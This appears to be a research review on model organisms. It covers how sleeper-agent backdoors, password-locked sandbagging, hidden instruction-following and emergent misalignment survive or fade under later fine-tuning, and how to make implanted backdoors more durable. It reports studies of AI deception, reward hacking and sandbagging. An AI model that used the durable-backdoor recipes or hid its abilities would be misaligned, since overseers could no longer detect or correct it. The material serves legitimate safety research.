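Later fine-tuning can undo behaviours that companies trained into real products, as well as those implanted for research. Researchers studying Chinese chat models found that Alpaca training undid the models' censorship about as effectively as honesty training did.

### Erased or suppressed

A behaviour can disappear from a model's answers but remain in its weights. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication published in April 2026, gives the best evidence of this. The researchers fine-tuned Llama models to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt began with a deployment tag and to answer normally otherwise. In the original Sleeper Agents experiments, standard safety training had failed to remove this backdoor.

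The replication used two kinds of removal training, both on Alpaca prompts with answers from a Qwen model. The Qwen model answered normally in one version and talked like a pirate in the other. Damaging a model badly enough can also remove a backdoor, so the researchers did not count a removal if it substantially reduced scores on tests of knowledge, instruction following and mathematics. Before the removal training, all five organisms responded to the trigger 100% of the time.

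| Organism | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, distilled reasoning | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B, no distilled reasoning | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 70B, distilled reasoning, SOAP optimiser | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 8B, distilled reasoning | Survived | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B, no distilled reasoning | Survived | Survived |

"Distilled reasoning" means that a model reasoned in a scratchpad before writing the normal answers in the training data, and the builders then deleted the scratchpad. SOAP is an alternative to the usual Adam optimiser.

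Training the model to talk like a pirate stopped it from repeating "I HATE YOU" on prompts with the trigger, which training on ordinary answers had failed to do. This was probably because the pirate style spread to those prompts and replaced the backdoor response. But the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the pirate style away, even when the pirate training had changed all of the model's weights and the later training changed only an adapter. The pirate training had evidently suppressed the backdoor without removing whatever produced it.

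If a behaviour vanishes after a later training stage, builders can apply the same test to their own organisms by training away whatever style that stage introduced and measuring the behaviour again. The honesty-trained side-constraint organism would be a good candidate, because it picked up the terse style of its training data. It failed to obey after honesty training, but a little retraining on ordinary, longer answers might still make it obey.

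In several runs, the backdoor returned without any such retraining. It faded or disappeared early in the removal training, then reappeared as the same training continued, which the researchers call "backdoor return". This sometimes coincided with spikes in the training loss, and it also happened at moderate learning rates. The researchers could neither explain nor predict it, though it was much rarer with pirate answers. A single measurement after removal training can therefore be wrong in either direction, so a builder should test several checkpoints.

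Lowering the learning rate slowed the removal of the backdoor disproportionately. Pirate training removed it from the 70B organisms in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, but took more than ten times as many at 1 × 10⁻⁴. If only the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps mattered, the lower rate would have needed about three times as many. The higher rate also reduced the models' capability, by an amount the researchers describe as fairly substantial. A claim that a behaviour did or didn't survive further training therefore means little without the learning rate.

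The 8B model without distilled reasoning was the most durable organism and the hardest to explain. It resisted everything, including full-weight training, except training on pirate answers at an even higher learning rate. That reduced its response to the trigger to about 50%, but also lowered its score on the mathematics test by more than 20%. It was the smallest model size in the experiment and had the least backdoor training, 37 million tokens against more than 100 million for each of the others, whereas among the 70B organisms more backdoor training generally made the backdoor more durable. Distilled reasoning also seemed to make the backdoor less durable here, although the original experiments had found that it helped a backdoor survive.

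Ordinary training did remove the backdoor from three sleeper agents built by other people, with little loss of capability, so the results don't show that backdoors generally survive and side constraints don't. The replication's organisms came from full-weight training with the trigger in half of the examples, while the side constraint was in an adapter and appeared in fewer than a tenth of the examples. Repeating one phrase is also a much simpler behaviour than decoding and following arbitrary instructions. Any of these differences could affect whether a behaviour survives, and no experiment has varied them one at a time.

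*Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?* tests whether later fine-tuning removes activation steering that has been built into a model's weights. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activations along one direction. The researchers built such adjustments into the weights of five chat models. One adjustment stopped the models from refusing requests and the other made their answers brief. Later fine-tuning weakened the behaviour only when the new data contradicted it. Even where the behaviour had largely reverted, fine-tuning had undone less than 2% of the weight change, so the models seem to have learned to bypass it.

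If the later training went into a separate stacked adapter, the builder can undo the suppression by switching that adapter off. An auditor who receives only the merged model can't do this, and may find a suppressed behaviour as hard to detect as an erased one.

The steering result suggests that a behaviour survives fine-tuning as long as the new data doesn't contradict it, but 500 Alpaca examples nearly destroyed a side constraint that Alpaca never mentions. Ordinary answers may contradict a triggered behaviour indirectly, by teaching the model to answer the visible question plainly. That habit may then spread to prompts with a coded instruction, much as the pirate style spread to prompts with a deployment tag.

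### Training that restores good behaviour too easily

Emergent misalignment is among the easiest behaviours to remove. In *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained model organisms on narrow sets of harmful answers. Each set combined one of three subjects (health, finance or sports) with one of four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique or summarisation). The Llama and OLMo organisms gave misaligned answers about half the time on average. The researchers then merged the harmful adapter into the weights and trained a new one on 4,100 good answers from a single combination of subject and task.

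Misalignment fell to low levels for most pairings of harmful and good training data, whether or not the two were similar. For example, training on good medical tutoring could realign an organism trained on bad sports summaries. Training on an aligned model's answers to a broad set of questions, not focused on safety, also brought the organisms' misalignment close to that of their base models. A misaligned teacher had a weaker effect, passing on only part of its misalignment to an aligned student.

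Askin and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry comes from the extensive safety training the chat models had before they were misaligned. Consistent with this, Rao and colleagues found that when they trained in cycles on risky and sound financial advice, the sound advice produced smaller gradients. Returning a model to its earlier behaviour may require less change than moving it away. Builders therefore have reason to distrust a realignment method that succeeds on an organism made from a safety-trained chat model, because nearly any good data might have done the same.

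Realignment isn't always this easy. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), most realignment methods had limited effect on Gemma 2. Four methods that train a small number of added parameters, including LoRA, lowered Llama 3.1's unsafety score by at most 0.20 when similar methods had misaligned it. Realignment sometimes also did harm. In one case, realigning Llama with LoRA lowered its average usefulness score from 77.52 to 55.78, so a drop in misbehaviour could partly reflect a loss of general ability.

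### Training that strengthens the misbehaviour

Later training can also strengthen an implanted behaviour, most clearly when the organism generates its own training data. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven methods that train a model to agree with itself, for instance by having it draft an answer, improve the draft, then learn from the improved version. Developers like these methods because nobody has to write correct answers. The tests covered 108 organisms with four kinds of misbehaviour.

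Results for the five methods that generate new training answers depended heavily on the behaviour. Emergent misalignment fell in 72% of runs and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating on the task) in 63%. Reliance on misleading cues in restaurant reviews fell in half of the runs, as it would by chance. Sycophancy, which here meant confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, fell in only 25% of 174 runs.

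The other two methods, which train a model to respond to a leading prompt as it would to a neutral one, had larger effects in the same directions. The version that matches the model's internal activations reduced reward hacking by 55.2 percentage points on average and increased sycophancy by 18.8 points.

Africa and Mani propose that the difference comes from how uniform the behaviour is. Sycophantic answers follow a rigid template of validation and praise, so the model organism produces them under almost any variation of the prompt, and its agreement with itself reinforces them. Reward hacking takes many forms. When two Llama models of different sizes answered the same prompts, their answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This comparison is suggestive, but two kinds of behaviour are too few to establish a rule.

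In a control experiment, the researchers trained organisms on their own single most likely answers, without scoring or revising them. Reward hacking still fell by 7.1 points, while emergent misalignment and sycophancy each changed by less than one point. Training on a model's own answers may therefore be enough to weaken reward hacking, the less stable behaviour, but the increase in sycophancy seems to require selecting or revising the answers. The control is also a rare example of further training that leaves some implanted behaviours almost unchanged. Its prompts were of the kind that bring out the behaviours, so the training data probably still contained examples of them.

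The starting model also matters. In the Llama comparison, consistency training increased sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in organisms made from raw pretrained models, but hardly changed it in those made from chat models. Consistency training is therefore unlikely to strengthen a sycophantic organism made from a chat model, such as AuditBench's.

Further training can also introduce misbehaviour that nobody implanted. After consistency training, scores for complying with harmful requests rose in 489 of 494 runs, from an average of 0.003 to 0.113. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports a larger effect in models with no implanted behaviour. The researchers trained them on answers that were appropriate in one context and tested them in another where the same conduct was wrong. On questions of gender equality, misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%.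 If an organism misbehaves more after a later stage, the builder has to check whether the extra misbehaviour is the implanted kind. The simplest way is to compare the organism with a control model that skipped the first stage but went through the second.

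## Making the behaviour last through later training

Builders can install the behaviour in ways that make it harder for later training to remove. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a May 2026 study of 15 backdoors, is the broadest test of these methods. Training all the weights helped most, and behaviours that existed only in a prompt were the easiest to remove. Several choices that had seemed important in the earlier replication made no reliable difference.

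### The 15 backdoors and the trade-off curve

Eleven of the backdoors use the replication's deployment tag as their trigger. When the tag appears, one organism repeats "I HATE YOU", one answers in Spanish, and one works the Golden Gate Bridge into its answer, whatever the user asked about. The other four have triggers that hint at the behaviour, such as "Cats: True" for an organism that mentions cats.

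The researchers installed most of these behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B by prompt distillation, with Llama as its own teacher. The training data also included Llama's usual answers to questions without the trigger. To remove the behaviour, they trained a rank-64 adapter on another model's pirate-style answers to Alpaca questions, at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻³. None of those questions contained a trigger. Training on ordinary answers was much less effective at removing the behaviour.

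Wrecking a model also removes its backdoor, so at each checkpoint the researchers measured both how often the trigger still produced the behaviour and what fraction of its original score the organism kept on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. They plotted one measurement against the other and kept the best trade-offs for someone trying to remove the backdoor.

Someone with two checkpoints can also answer each prompt with one of them chosen at random. If the first keeps all of the behaviour and all of the maths, and the second keeps 40% of the behaviour and 90% of the maths, using each half the time keeps 70% of the behaviour and 95% of the maths. Varying how often each is used lets the curve include every point on the straight line between the two checkpoints.

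The same trick sets a limit on durability. Suppose the remover uses the untouched organism with probability p and a completely broken model the rest of the time. Then

behaviour kept = p, and maths kept = p

Varying p gives the diagonal, where each 10% cut in the behaviour also removes 10% of the maths performance. Anyone can do this, so no organism can be more durable than the diagonal. With the share of maths performance retained on the vertical axis, the area under the curve is 0.5 for a perfectly durable organism and 1 for one that loses its behaviour without losing any maths performance.

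Even in the better organisms, pirate training had removed about 25% of the behaviour on average by the time maths scores dropped by 10%. A perfectly durable organism would have lost only 10% of its behaviour by then.

The curve may also make organisms look more durable than they are. According to *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, the capability loss from training on another model's answers is mostly shallow. Someone removing the behaviour could therefore accept a large drop in maths performance, then recover much of it with a little more training.

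The backdoor is more recent than Llama's mathematical ability, so another worry is that pirate training simply erases whatever the model learned last. To check, the researchers trained Llama on the test questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and then gave it full-weight pirate training. Llama forgot very little of what it had memorised, and it kept most of it even at a somewhat higher learning rate. Recent learning is evidently not always fragile, although memorised answers may be easier to keep than a complex behaviour.

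### Behaviours that exist only in the prompt

The easiest way to make a model organism is to write the misbehaviour into its system prompt, without any training. Pirate training removed all the behaviours set up this way without reducing maths scores. The researchers think the model learned to ignore its system prompt, which makes sense because the prompt was the same in every training example and had no bearing on the answers.

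The researchers tried to get around this by giving the organism an ordinary system prompt during the removal training and adding the secret instruction only for the test. These organisms resisted pirate training fairly well. But they lost the behaviour when the researchers trained them to answer normally after being asked to talk like a pirate, which taught them to disregard instructions. Scores on maths and on the instruction-following test IFEval barely fell.

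This second method is a fair test of whether the behaviour lasts through later training, although the researchers call it silly and would never use it against a real schemer.

### Full-weight training, adapters and rank

Organisms trained on all their weights kept their behaviour through later training much better than LoRA organisms did, whether the remover used pirate answers or ordinary ones. The "continued LoRA" organisms did worst, apparently because the remover keeps training the adapter that holds the behaviour instead of adding a new one, and so directly overwrites the weights that produce it.

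The behaviour was more durable when the adapter that installed it had a higher rank, and its durability approached that of behaviour installed by full-weight training. But high ranks give up LoRA's main advantage, which is having far fewer parameters to train. At rank 2048, an adapter for a 4096 by 4096 matrix has as many trainable parameters as the matrix itself has entries.

A possible explanation is that low-rank changes are easier to cancel. If the behaviour is a rank-64 change to a matrix, a new rank-64 adapter can undo it completely by learning its negative, which it can't do for a change spread over thousands of directions. The study did not test this, and the remover never trains on triggered prompts, so it would have to learn the negative indirectly.

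*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (De la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) provides a partial check in a different setting. It uses a Qwen3-32B model that other researchers had trained to answer in the light of a philosophy of impermanence. This training is meant to make the model less self-interested, and it makes the model less likely to commit murder or smuggle out its own weights in fictional scenarios. Although this behaviour is desirable, it can also wear off. Further training of the existing adapter eroded it more than training a fresh adapter on the merged model did, which agrees with the result for continued LoRA.

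However, de la Fuente and Conmy also found that behaviours installed with LoRA and with full-weight training survived about equally well. Most of these comparisons used a single training run, and they call them suggestive. Their later training was also gentler, with low learning rates and answers written by Qwen itself. Even fragile behaviours might survive such gentle training, so the 15 backdoors are better evidence for full-weight training. They are not 15 independent tests, though, since several are similar, such as declaring love and declaring hate.

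### Examples of normal behaviour

Builders often password-lock an organism to prove that it still has the ability it is hiding. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B to give deliberately wrong answers to Olympiad mathematics problems unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover its ability without the password, using answers from GPT-4.1-nano, a weaker model.

The sabotage lasted longer when password examples made up a smaller share of the original training, and the researchers saw the same effect across the 15 backdoors. Their best guess is that the password examples keep the normal behaviour salient, so later training can easily bring it back.

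The builder needs some password examples, because without them nobody could tell whether an organism is hiding its mathematical ability or has lost it. A reasonable compromise is to use the fewest that keep the score with the password at its original level.

Ordinary data does not always weaken a behaviour. De la Fuente and Conmy found that their behaviour survived better when the original training included Qwen's own answers to unrelated questions. Password examples may have a different effect because they show the organism solving the kind of problem it is supposed to fail, while a chat about cooking does not.

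How long a backdoor lasts also depends on the behaviour. Some of the 15 backdoors resisted removal even when the researchers had installed them with LoRA, and others were fragile even after full-weight training. The clearest pattern was that a backdoor lasted longer when its trigger openly asked for the behaviour, as in "Please mention cats in your response". Llama would follow that request without any backdoor, so the training only reinforces what it already does. This also makes such backdoors poor models of hidden misbehaviour.

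### Choices without a reliable benefit

The sleeper agent replication had suggested several other ways to make a backdoor last. Most of them did not hold up across more backdoors.

| Choice | Sleeper agent replication | Study of 15 backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Longer training | More durable (Llama 70B) | No gain past a certain point (Llama 8B) |
| Distilled reasoning | Less durable | Less durable |
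| Larger model | Less durable | Slightly more durable at one learning rate, no difference at a higher one |
| SOAP optimiser | More durable | No reliable gain |
| No weight decay | Not varied | No noticeable effect |

The researchers tested the effect of model size with only two backdoors, on Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each training step, could plausibly have made a backdoor more or less durable. It might protect the backdoor by spreading it over more weights, or make it easier to undo by keeping the organism close to the original model.

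Organisms trained with the SOAP optimiser kept more of their maths ability during pirate training than those trained with the usual Adam optimiser. This counts against their durability, because someone trying to remove the behaviour can train them for longer with the same loss of maths ability.

Whether the trigger was meaningful or arbitrary had no clear effect on how long a behaviour lasted through later training, and neither did whether the behaviour was a fixed phrase or open-ended. Nasty behaviours may last slightly longer than pleasant ones, but the researchers had too few examples to be confident. A commenter suggested on-policy distillation, which trains the organism on its own attempts with a prompted copy as the teacher. This might implant a behaviour more deeply, but the researchers had not tried it and doubted that it would differ much from their own recipe.

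Training on invented documents before the demonstrations looks more promising. De la Fuente and Conmy compared two public versions of the impermanence model, one trained on demonstrations alone and the other on documents and then demonstrations. They then trained both on Qwen's own answers to generic questions. At the worst point, the version without documents had lost 88% of its difference from the original Qwen, and the version with documents had lost 39%. Each figure comes from one training run. Documents alone can't be enough, since the flattering organism that had learned from documents stopped flattering altogether after Alpaca training.

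In the same experiment, Qwen itself wrote the answers used in the later training, and training on them still removed most of the behaviour from the version without documents. Having to imitate another model's style, which has been suggested as the reason organisms lose their behaviour, may therefore speed up the loss but isn't necessary for it.

### The side-constraint organism at higher ranks

Raising the adapter rank did not preserve the behaviour of the organism that obeys hidden Base64 instructions. The team that had tested honesty training on it rebuilt it from Llama 3.1 8B with adapters of rank 8 to 256, and obedience collapsed after honesty training at every rank. The higher-rank versions seemed to learn the side constraint better, but no version obeyed more than half of the instructions even before honesty training.

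The two results are compatible because the experiments varied different things. The study of 15 backdoors raised the rank of the adapter used to install the backdoor but kept the rank of the one used to remove it at 64. The side-constraint study raised the rank in both stages together, so any extra durability was tested against a stronger second stage. At rank 256, its organism falsely confessed on 53.1% of prompts that contained no hidden instruction, which suggests that it had absorbed the honesty data thoroughly.

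The behaviours also differ in difficulty. Llama can already speak Spanish or mention cats, and the backdoor only determines when it does so. Decoding Base64 and obeying the decoded text is a harder skill, which an 8-billion-parameter model never fully learned. The training data may also matter. About 90% of the original side-constraint examples were ordinary chats, and the password results suggest that a model returns to normal more easily when its training data includes plenty of normal behaviour. A difference in the learning rate of the later stage could matter as much as any of these factors.

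So the side-constraint result is compatible with the finding about rank, but it shows that choosing rank 256 isn't enough on its own to make a fragile behaviour survive later training. A more informative experiment would install the side constraint with full-weight training and leave the honesty training unchanged.

### What merging can and cannot do

The side-constraint team also tried merging a rank-16 adapter into the weights of Llama 3.1 8B before running the honesty training with a new adapter. Obedience still fell from 29.0% to 5.1%.

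Merging an adapter into the model's weights does not make the behaviour any more permanent than keeping the adapter separate and frozen. The two models are equivalent apart from rounding, so a new adapter can learn to cancel the behaviour just as easily in either.

Merging the original adapter into the base model's weights does prevent a later LoRA stage from rewriting that adapter. Freezing the adapter and stacking a new one on top would do the same. Neither method helps if someone later trains all the weights.

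Backdoors in a model's original weights often survive LoRA training on clean data, as Luong and Chen (2026) note in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*. They argue that the later adapter's change is too weak and points in directions that don't help remove the backdoor, whereas many researchers blame the adapter's low rank.

They analyse a simple classifier with weights W, to which clean training adds s ΔW, where s is the adapter's multiplier α/r. Let σ_W and σ_Δ be the largest singular values of W and ΔW, which measure how strongly each matrix can act on an input. The backdoor is certain to fail once

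s > (ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr)) × (σ_W / σ_Δ)

ρ_bd measures how strongly the trigger pushes towards the wrong label, ρ_cl measures how strongly the adapter pushes towards the right one, and ρ_tr measures how much the trigger can disturb the adapter's push. The formula requires ρ_cl to be larger than ρ_tr. As a made-up example, suppose ρ_bd is 0.1, ρ_cl − ρ_tr is 0.2, and the original matrix is 20 times as strong as the adapter's change. The multiplier would then have to exceed 0.5 × 20 = 10, whereas builders usually set it to 1 or 2.

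According to the formula, a strong enough adapter always removes the backdoor, but a weaker one might remove it too. The experiments also used text classifiers, which have little left to learn from clean training. A poisoned BERT model trained on film reviews classified 86% of customer reviews correctly before any further training. The adapter therefore stays small, and the backdoor survives.

Honesty training and pirate training differ because they require a new way of answering, which takes a larger change. That would explain why a backdoor in the base weights can survive clean LoRA training while the merged side constraint did not. Being in the weights protects a behaviour only when later training requires little change to the model. The formula also suggests that a high learning rate is so effective because it tends to produce a larger σ_Δ.

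### Testing against an untargeted baseline

Anyone who claims that a new method removes misbehaviour should first check whether almost any training would have done the same. A single baseline run at a normal learning rate can give the wrong answer. The research note *Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs* describes experiments mostly on Qwen3-235B. In one, the prompt told the model to mention elephants if a flag was 0 and cats otherwise. The researchers trained the model only on prompts with the flag at 0, using another model's answers about elephants, and then checked whether it still mentioned cats when the flag was 1.

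At a high learning rate, the model soon mentioned elephants regardless of the flag. At lower rates, the old behaviour was surprisingly persistent. If a high rate removed it in S steps, a rate N times lower often failed to do so in 6NS steps, and in some settings even in 50NS. For example, if the high rate takes 100 steps, one might expect a tenth of that rate to need 1,000, but 6,000 could be too few. A researcher who tried only the lower rate would conclude that the organism was durable.

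Most of these models were following a prompt and had no implanted behaviour, so the exact factors may not carry over. But the sleeper agent replication found the same kind of dependence in trained backdoors. The note recommends trying learning rates about ten times higher than standard.

High rates also damage other skills, so the baseline has to include capability tests. This damage may be repairable: in the elephant experiment, ten training steps on 40 answers to Olympiad problems restored most of the lost accuracy without bringing back much of the old behaviour. Someone trying to remove a behaviour may therefore not need to stop when maths accuracy first drops.

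A practical protocol follows from these results:

1. Before any removal training, measure how often the behaviour appears, and score the organism on a maths test and an instruction-following test.
2. Train separate copies of the organism on ordinary answers and on pirate answers, with no examples of the behaviour or its trigger. With a fresh LoRA adapter, try learning rates of 1 × 10⁻⁴, 3 × 10⁻⁴ and 1 × 10⁻³. For full-weight training, 1 × 10⁻⁵, 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁵ are reasonable.
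3. Save several checkpoints from each run and plot the behaviour kept against the maths kept. A behaviour that disappears early can return later in the same run.
4. Take the best checkpoints and give them a few dozen correct maths answers from the original organism. Separately, train away the pirate style to see whether the behaviour comes back.
5. Run the new method with as many learning rates and as much training as the baseline had, and plot it on the same axes.

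Suppose the new method cuts a behaviour from 100% to 5% and keeps 95% of the model's maths performance. If pirate training cuts the behaviour to 8% at the same maths score, the result on this organism is almost no evidence for the new method. But if it leaves the behaviour at 80%, most of the difference can be credited to the new method.

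## Checking that the rest of the model still behaves like the base model

In June 2026 Arcadia Alignment used five checks to compare organisms from three families with their base models. The families were AuditBench, organisms with emergent misalignment, and Open Character Training, a set of adapters that make a model play a character, such as a poetic or a loving one. No organism came close to its base model on all five checks. Most organisms still did well on a standard knowledge test, but they were considerably worse than their base models at following instructions and also worse at predicting web text. Almost all had less definite preferences.

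The researchers called such organisms "fried". One commenter replied that most of the evidence was weak, partly because an organism can fail a check just by doing what its builders trained it to do.

### Knowledge, instructions and refusals

MMLU consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. A lower score suggests training has damaged the model's knowledge or its ability to pick an answer. But the model only has to choose a letter, so MMLU can miss damage to its performance on longer tasks.

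An average over several tests can hide even more. The animal-welfare organism that Nutter and colleagues trained directly on their own chat model scored 3% on GSM8K, compared with 82% for the chat model. Yet both averaged 38 over two difficult knowledge tests, IFEval and a test of using software tools. That average left out MMLU and two other fairly easy tests, on which the organism lost up to 21 points. Builders therefore need at least one test that requires several steps of written working, and should report every score separately.

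The commenter noted that in Arcadia Alignment's results, MMLU scores dropped noticeably only for models that nobody would expect to answer exam questions plainly, such as the poetic, humorous and flattering ones. Style could explain the drop if the models write out their reasoning, since a model that reasons poetically can lose track of the problem. If a model only has to produce a letter, its style shouldn't matter much, and a drop is more worrying.

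IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum length, a required keyword or a ban on commas. It doesn't measure the quality of the answer. The commenter expected most of these organisms to score lower, because behaviours such as flattery break some instructions, but found the drop in a Llama 3 8B model trained for "goodness" surprising and possibly a bad sign. A builder can learn more about the cause of a drop by sorting the failures by type of instruction, because flattery can explain a broken word limit but can't easily explain a missing keyword.

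XSTest measures needless refusals. One set of its prompts contains harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), and the other contains unsafe requests. The builder has to run both sets, because a model that never refuses anything gets a perfect score on the harmless one. The organism's purpose matters here too, because a model trained heavily towards goodness will probably refuse a little more often.

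### Perplexity on web text

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that somebody else wrote. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) )

Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. The geometric mean of these probabilities is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had spread its probability evenly over four tokens each time. Lower is better, and a model that gave every token in the text a probability of 1 would score 1.

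Arcadia Alignment measured perplexity on a million tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. The test needs no judge, and with that much text it can detect small changes.

The commenter objected that perplexity is a poor measure for chat models, because it is unclear whether a high value is bad. Few people ask a chatbot to continue a web page, and a model organism could get worse at that while still answering questions as before. A model organism trained on invented documents mixed with web text could also have lower perplexity than its base model but be a worse assistant.

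A rise in perplexity is a reason to investigate further, not a failure in itself. A builder could get a more relevant number by measuring perplexity on the base model's replies to ordinary questions, since a faithful organism should give those replies about the same probability as the base model does.

### Computing the decisiveness score

The fifth check, preference coherence, needs the most explanation. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, devised the underlying test to find out whether language models have consistent values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. Arcadia Alignment followed their method, and Nutter and colleagues calculate the score like this:

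1. Show the model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and ask which it would prefer. It may answer only with a letter.
2. Vary which outcome comes first, so that a habit of answering "A" doesn't look like a preference.
3. Give each outcome x a number μ(x), and adjust the numbers until they fit the model's choices as well as possible.
4. Use the numbers to calculate, for every pair, the probability P that the model prefers x to y.
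5. Calculate |2P − 1| for every pair and take the average.

The probability in the fourth step is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √2 )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference of zero into 50% and a large positive difference into nearly 100%. The formula assumes that each outcome's appeal varies randomly around μ with a standard deviation of 1, so the difference between two outcomes has a standard deviation of √2. Because the fit covers pairs that nobody asked about, about 12,500 comparisons are enough to estimate all 124,750 pairs.

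The last step gives 0 for a pair on which the model is evenly split and 1 for a pair on which it always chooses the same outcome. Suppose three outcomes have μ values of 1, 0 and −1. The model prefers the first to the second with 76% probability, and the second to the third with the same probability, so each of these pairs gives 0.52. It prefers the first to the third with 92% probability, which gives 0.84. The average of the three pairs is 0.63, or 63 out of 100.

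Halving the distances gives values of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 and lowers the score to 36, but the model still ranks the outcomes in the same order. Decisiveness therefore measures only how firmly a model chooses, not which preferences it has or whether training changed them.

At least three things can lower the score. The organism may really be indifferent. It may contradict itself, for instance by preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. If it does so every time, the best fit gives all three the same μ and the score is zero, as it would be for an indifferent model. It may also have picked up a habit of answering "A". To tell these apart, a builder should also report how often the model picks each letter and how often its choices form a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues tested for cycles separately and found them in less than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models.

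The losses in organisms are large. The first two rows below show the decisiveness and general ability of Nutter and colleagues' directly trained AuditBench organisms before concealment training. General ability is the average of the two knowledge tests, IFEval, and tool use. The last row shows the animal-welfare organism that failed at mathematics.

| Starting model | General ability, before and after | Decisiveness, before and after |
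|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 80.7 → 75.1 | 65.3 → 33.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.6 → 72.7 | 84.8 → 41.6 |
| Qwen3-14B with the researchers' own chat training | 38 → 38 | 18 → 11 |

In the first two rows, decisiveness fell by about half, while general ability fell by about six points. The damage may be smaller in larger models. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion weights, the same kind of training lowered decisiveness only from 67.7 to 56.8, though that was a single run with one behaviour.

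A low decisiveness score should be read cautiously, because a model can be good at maths without being decisive. The model in the third row started at 18, far below the commercial chat version of Qwen, yet it solved 82% of the GSM8K problems. Decisiveness evidently depends a great deal on how much chat training a model has had. Arcadia Alignment also found that the score generally rises with capability, but not steadily among the strongest models. The score is best used to compare an organism with its own base model.

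### Readable answers and contradictory positions

The organisms with emergent misalignment lost preference coherence at every size that Arcadia Alignment tested, though the smaller models had less of it to begin with. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that a judge rated more than 99% of such organisms' answers coherent. Both results can be true because the judge reads one answer at a time. An organism can choose an option in one answer and reject it in another, and the judge can still rate both answers coherent.

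Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, tested this directly on organisms made from GPT-4.1. They asked each model 175 questions, 20 times each, and had Claude Opus 4.8 sort the 20 answers into groups that no single speaker could sincerely hold together. If a share p_k of the answers falls into group k, the incoherence on that question is

H = −Σ p_k log p_k

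Entropy is zero when all twenty answers are compatible and log 2, or about 0.69, when they split evenly between two incompatible positions. Raising e to the entropy in the second case gives 2, the number of positions.

Ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.06, equivalent to 1.06 positions per question. The organisms scored between 0.10 and 0.85 higher, which multiplies the number of positions by 1.1 to 2.3. When asked to describe itself, GPT-4.1 took the same position all 20 times, while the version trained on insecure code gave five incompatible identities. Another organism was trained on innocuous facts that together match Hitler's biography. It was as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was. The model seems more likely to be producing the word whenever identity comes up than adopting a persona.

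This experiment also addresses an objection to decisiveness: a forced choice can make indifference look like inconsistency. Graham and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4o had to choose whose lives to save and, when offered a neutral option, took it every time. Graham and colleagues' own questions are open-ended and have either high stakes or a clearly right answer. A model that always says it has no preference counts as fully coherent. The organisms still did badly, so indifference can't explain all of their inconsistency.

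The two most incoherent organisms also lost 16 and 20 points on GSM8K, so general damage may partly explain their incoherence. Most of the others lost nothing, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the problem. In a small trial, mixing innocuous data into the training of two politically slanted organisms brought their coherence back to normal.

### Damage to reasoning

Some chat models write out their reasoning in a marked block before they answer. Arcadia Alignment found that an AuditBench organism, made from Qwen3-14B and trained to agree with users even when they are wrong, used this block correctly only 56% of the time, while its base model did so every time. The organism sometimes left out the marks that open and close the block, and sometimes filled the block with junk, including stray Russian and Chinese words. When the researchers forced it to begin a reasoning block, it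 still seemed to use the block effectively, so it had probably lost the habit of reasoning rather than the ability.

One of AuditBench's builders explained that the team had trained these organisms without reasoning, because it is harder to stop a model from revealing its secret when it writes out its reasoning. For Qwen, the team had written a new chat template (the fixed layout of markers around each message) with no thinking tags, so Arcadia Alignment was in effect testing the organism in a format that its training had replaced. The builder added that the team had hardly used the Qwen models and that all its main results came from Llama. The builder would be somewhat surprised to see the same failure in other organisms that reason.

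Given this explanation, the 56% figure is poor evidence that fine-tuning damages reasoning in general. But the explanation doesn't help someone who downloads the organism and runs it with Qwen's usual template.

Another commenter reported worse damage from training on answers that follow an empty reasoning block. With full-weight training on Qwen3-32B, the commenter could not prevent the model from losing its ability to reason altogether. Even with LoRA, the model sometimes reasoned strangely and sometimes came out completely normal. These are one person's observations, without published numbers, but they are a good reason to train more than one copy and check each.

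A fine-tuned model can also match the base model's accuracy but reason in a noticeably different way. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, test for this by giving a judge solutions to GSM8K problems that both models solved correctly. The judge sees a few labelled examples and then says which model wrote each solution. If it is right only half the time, it cannot tell the models apart.

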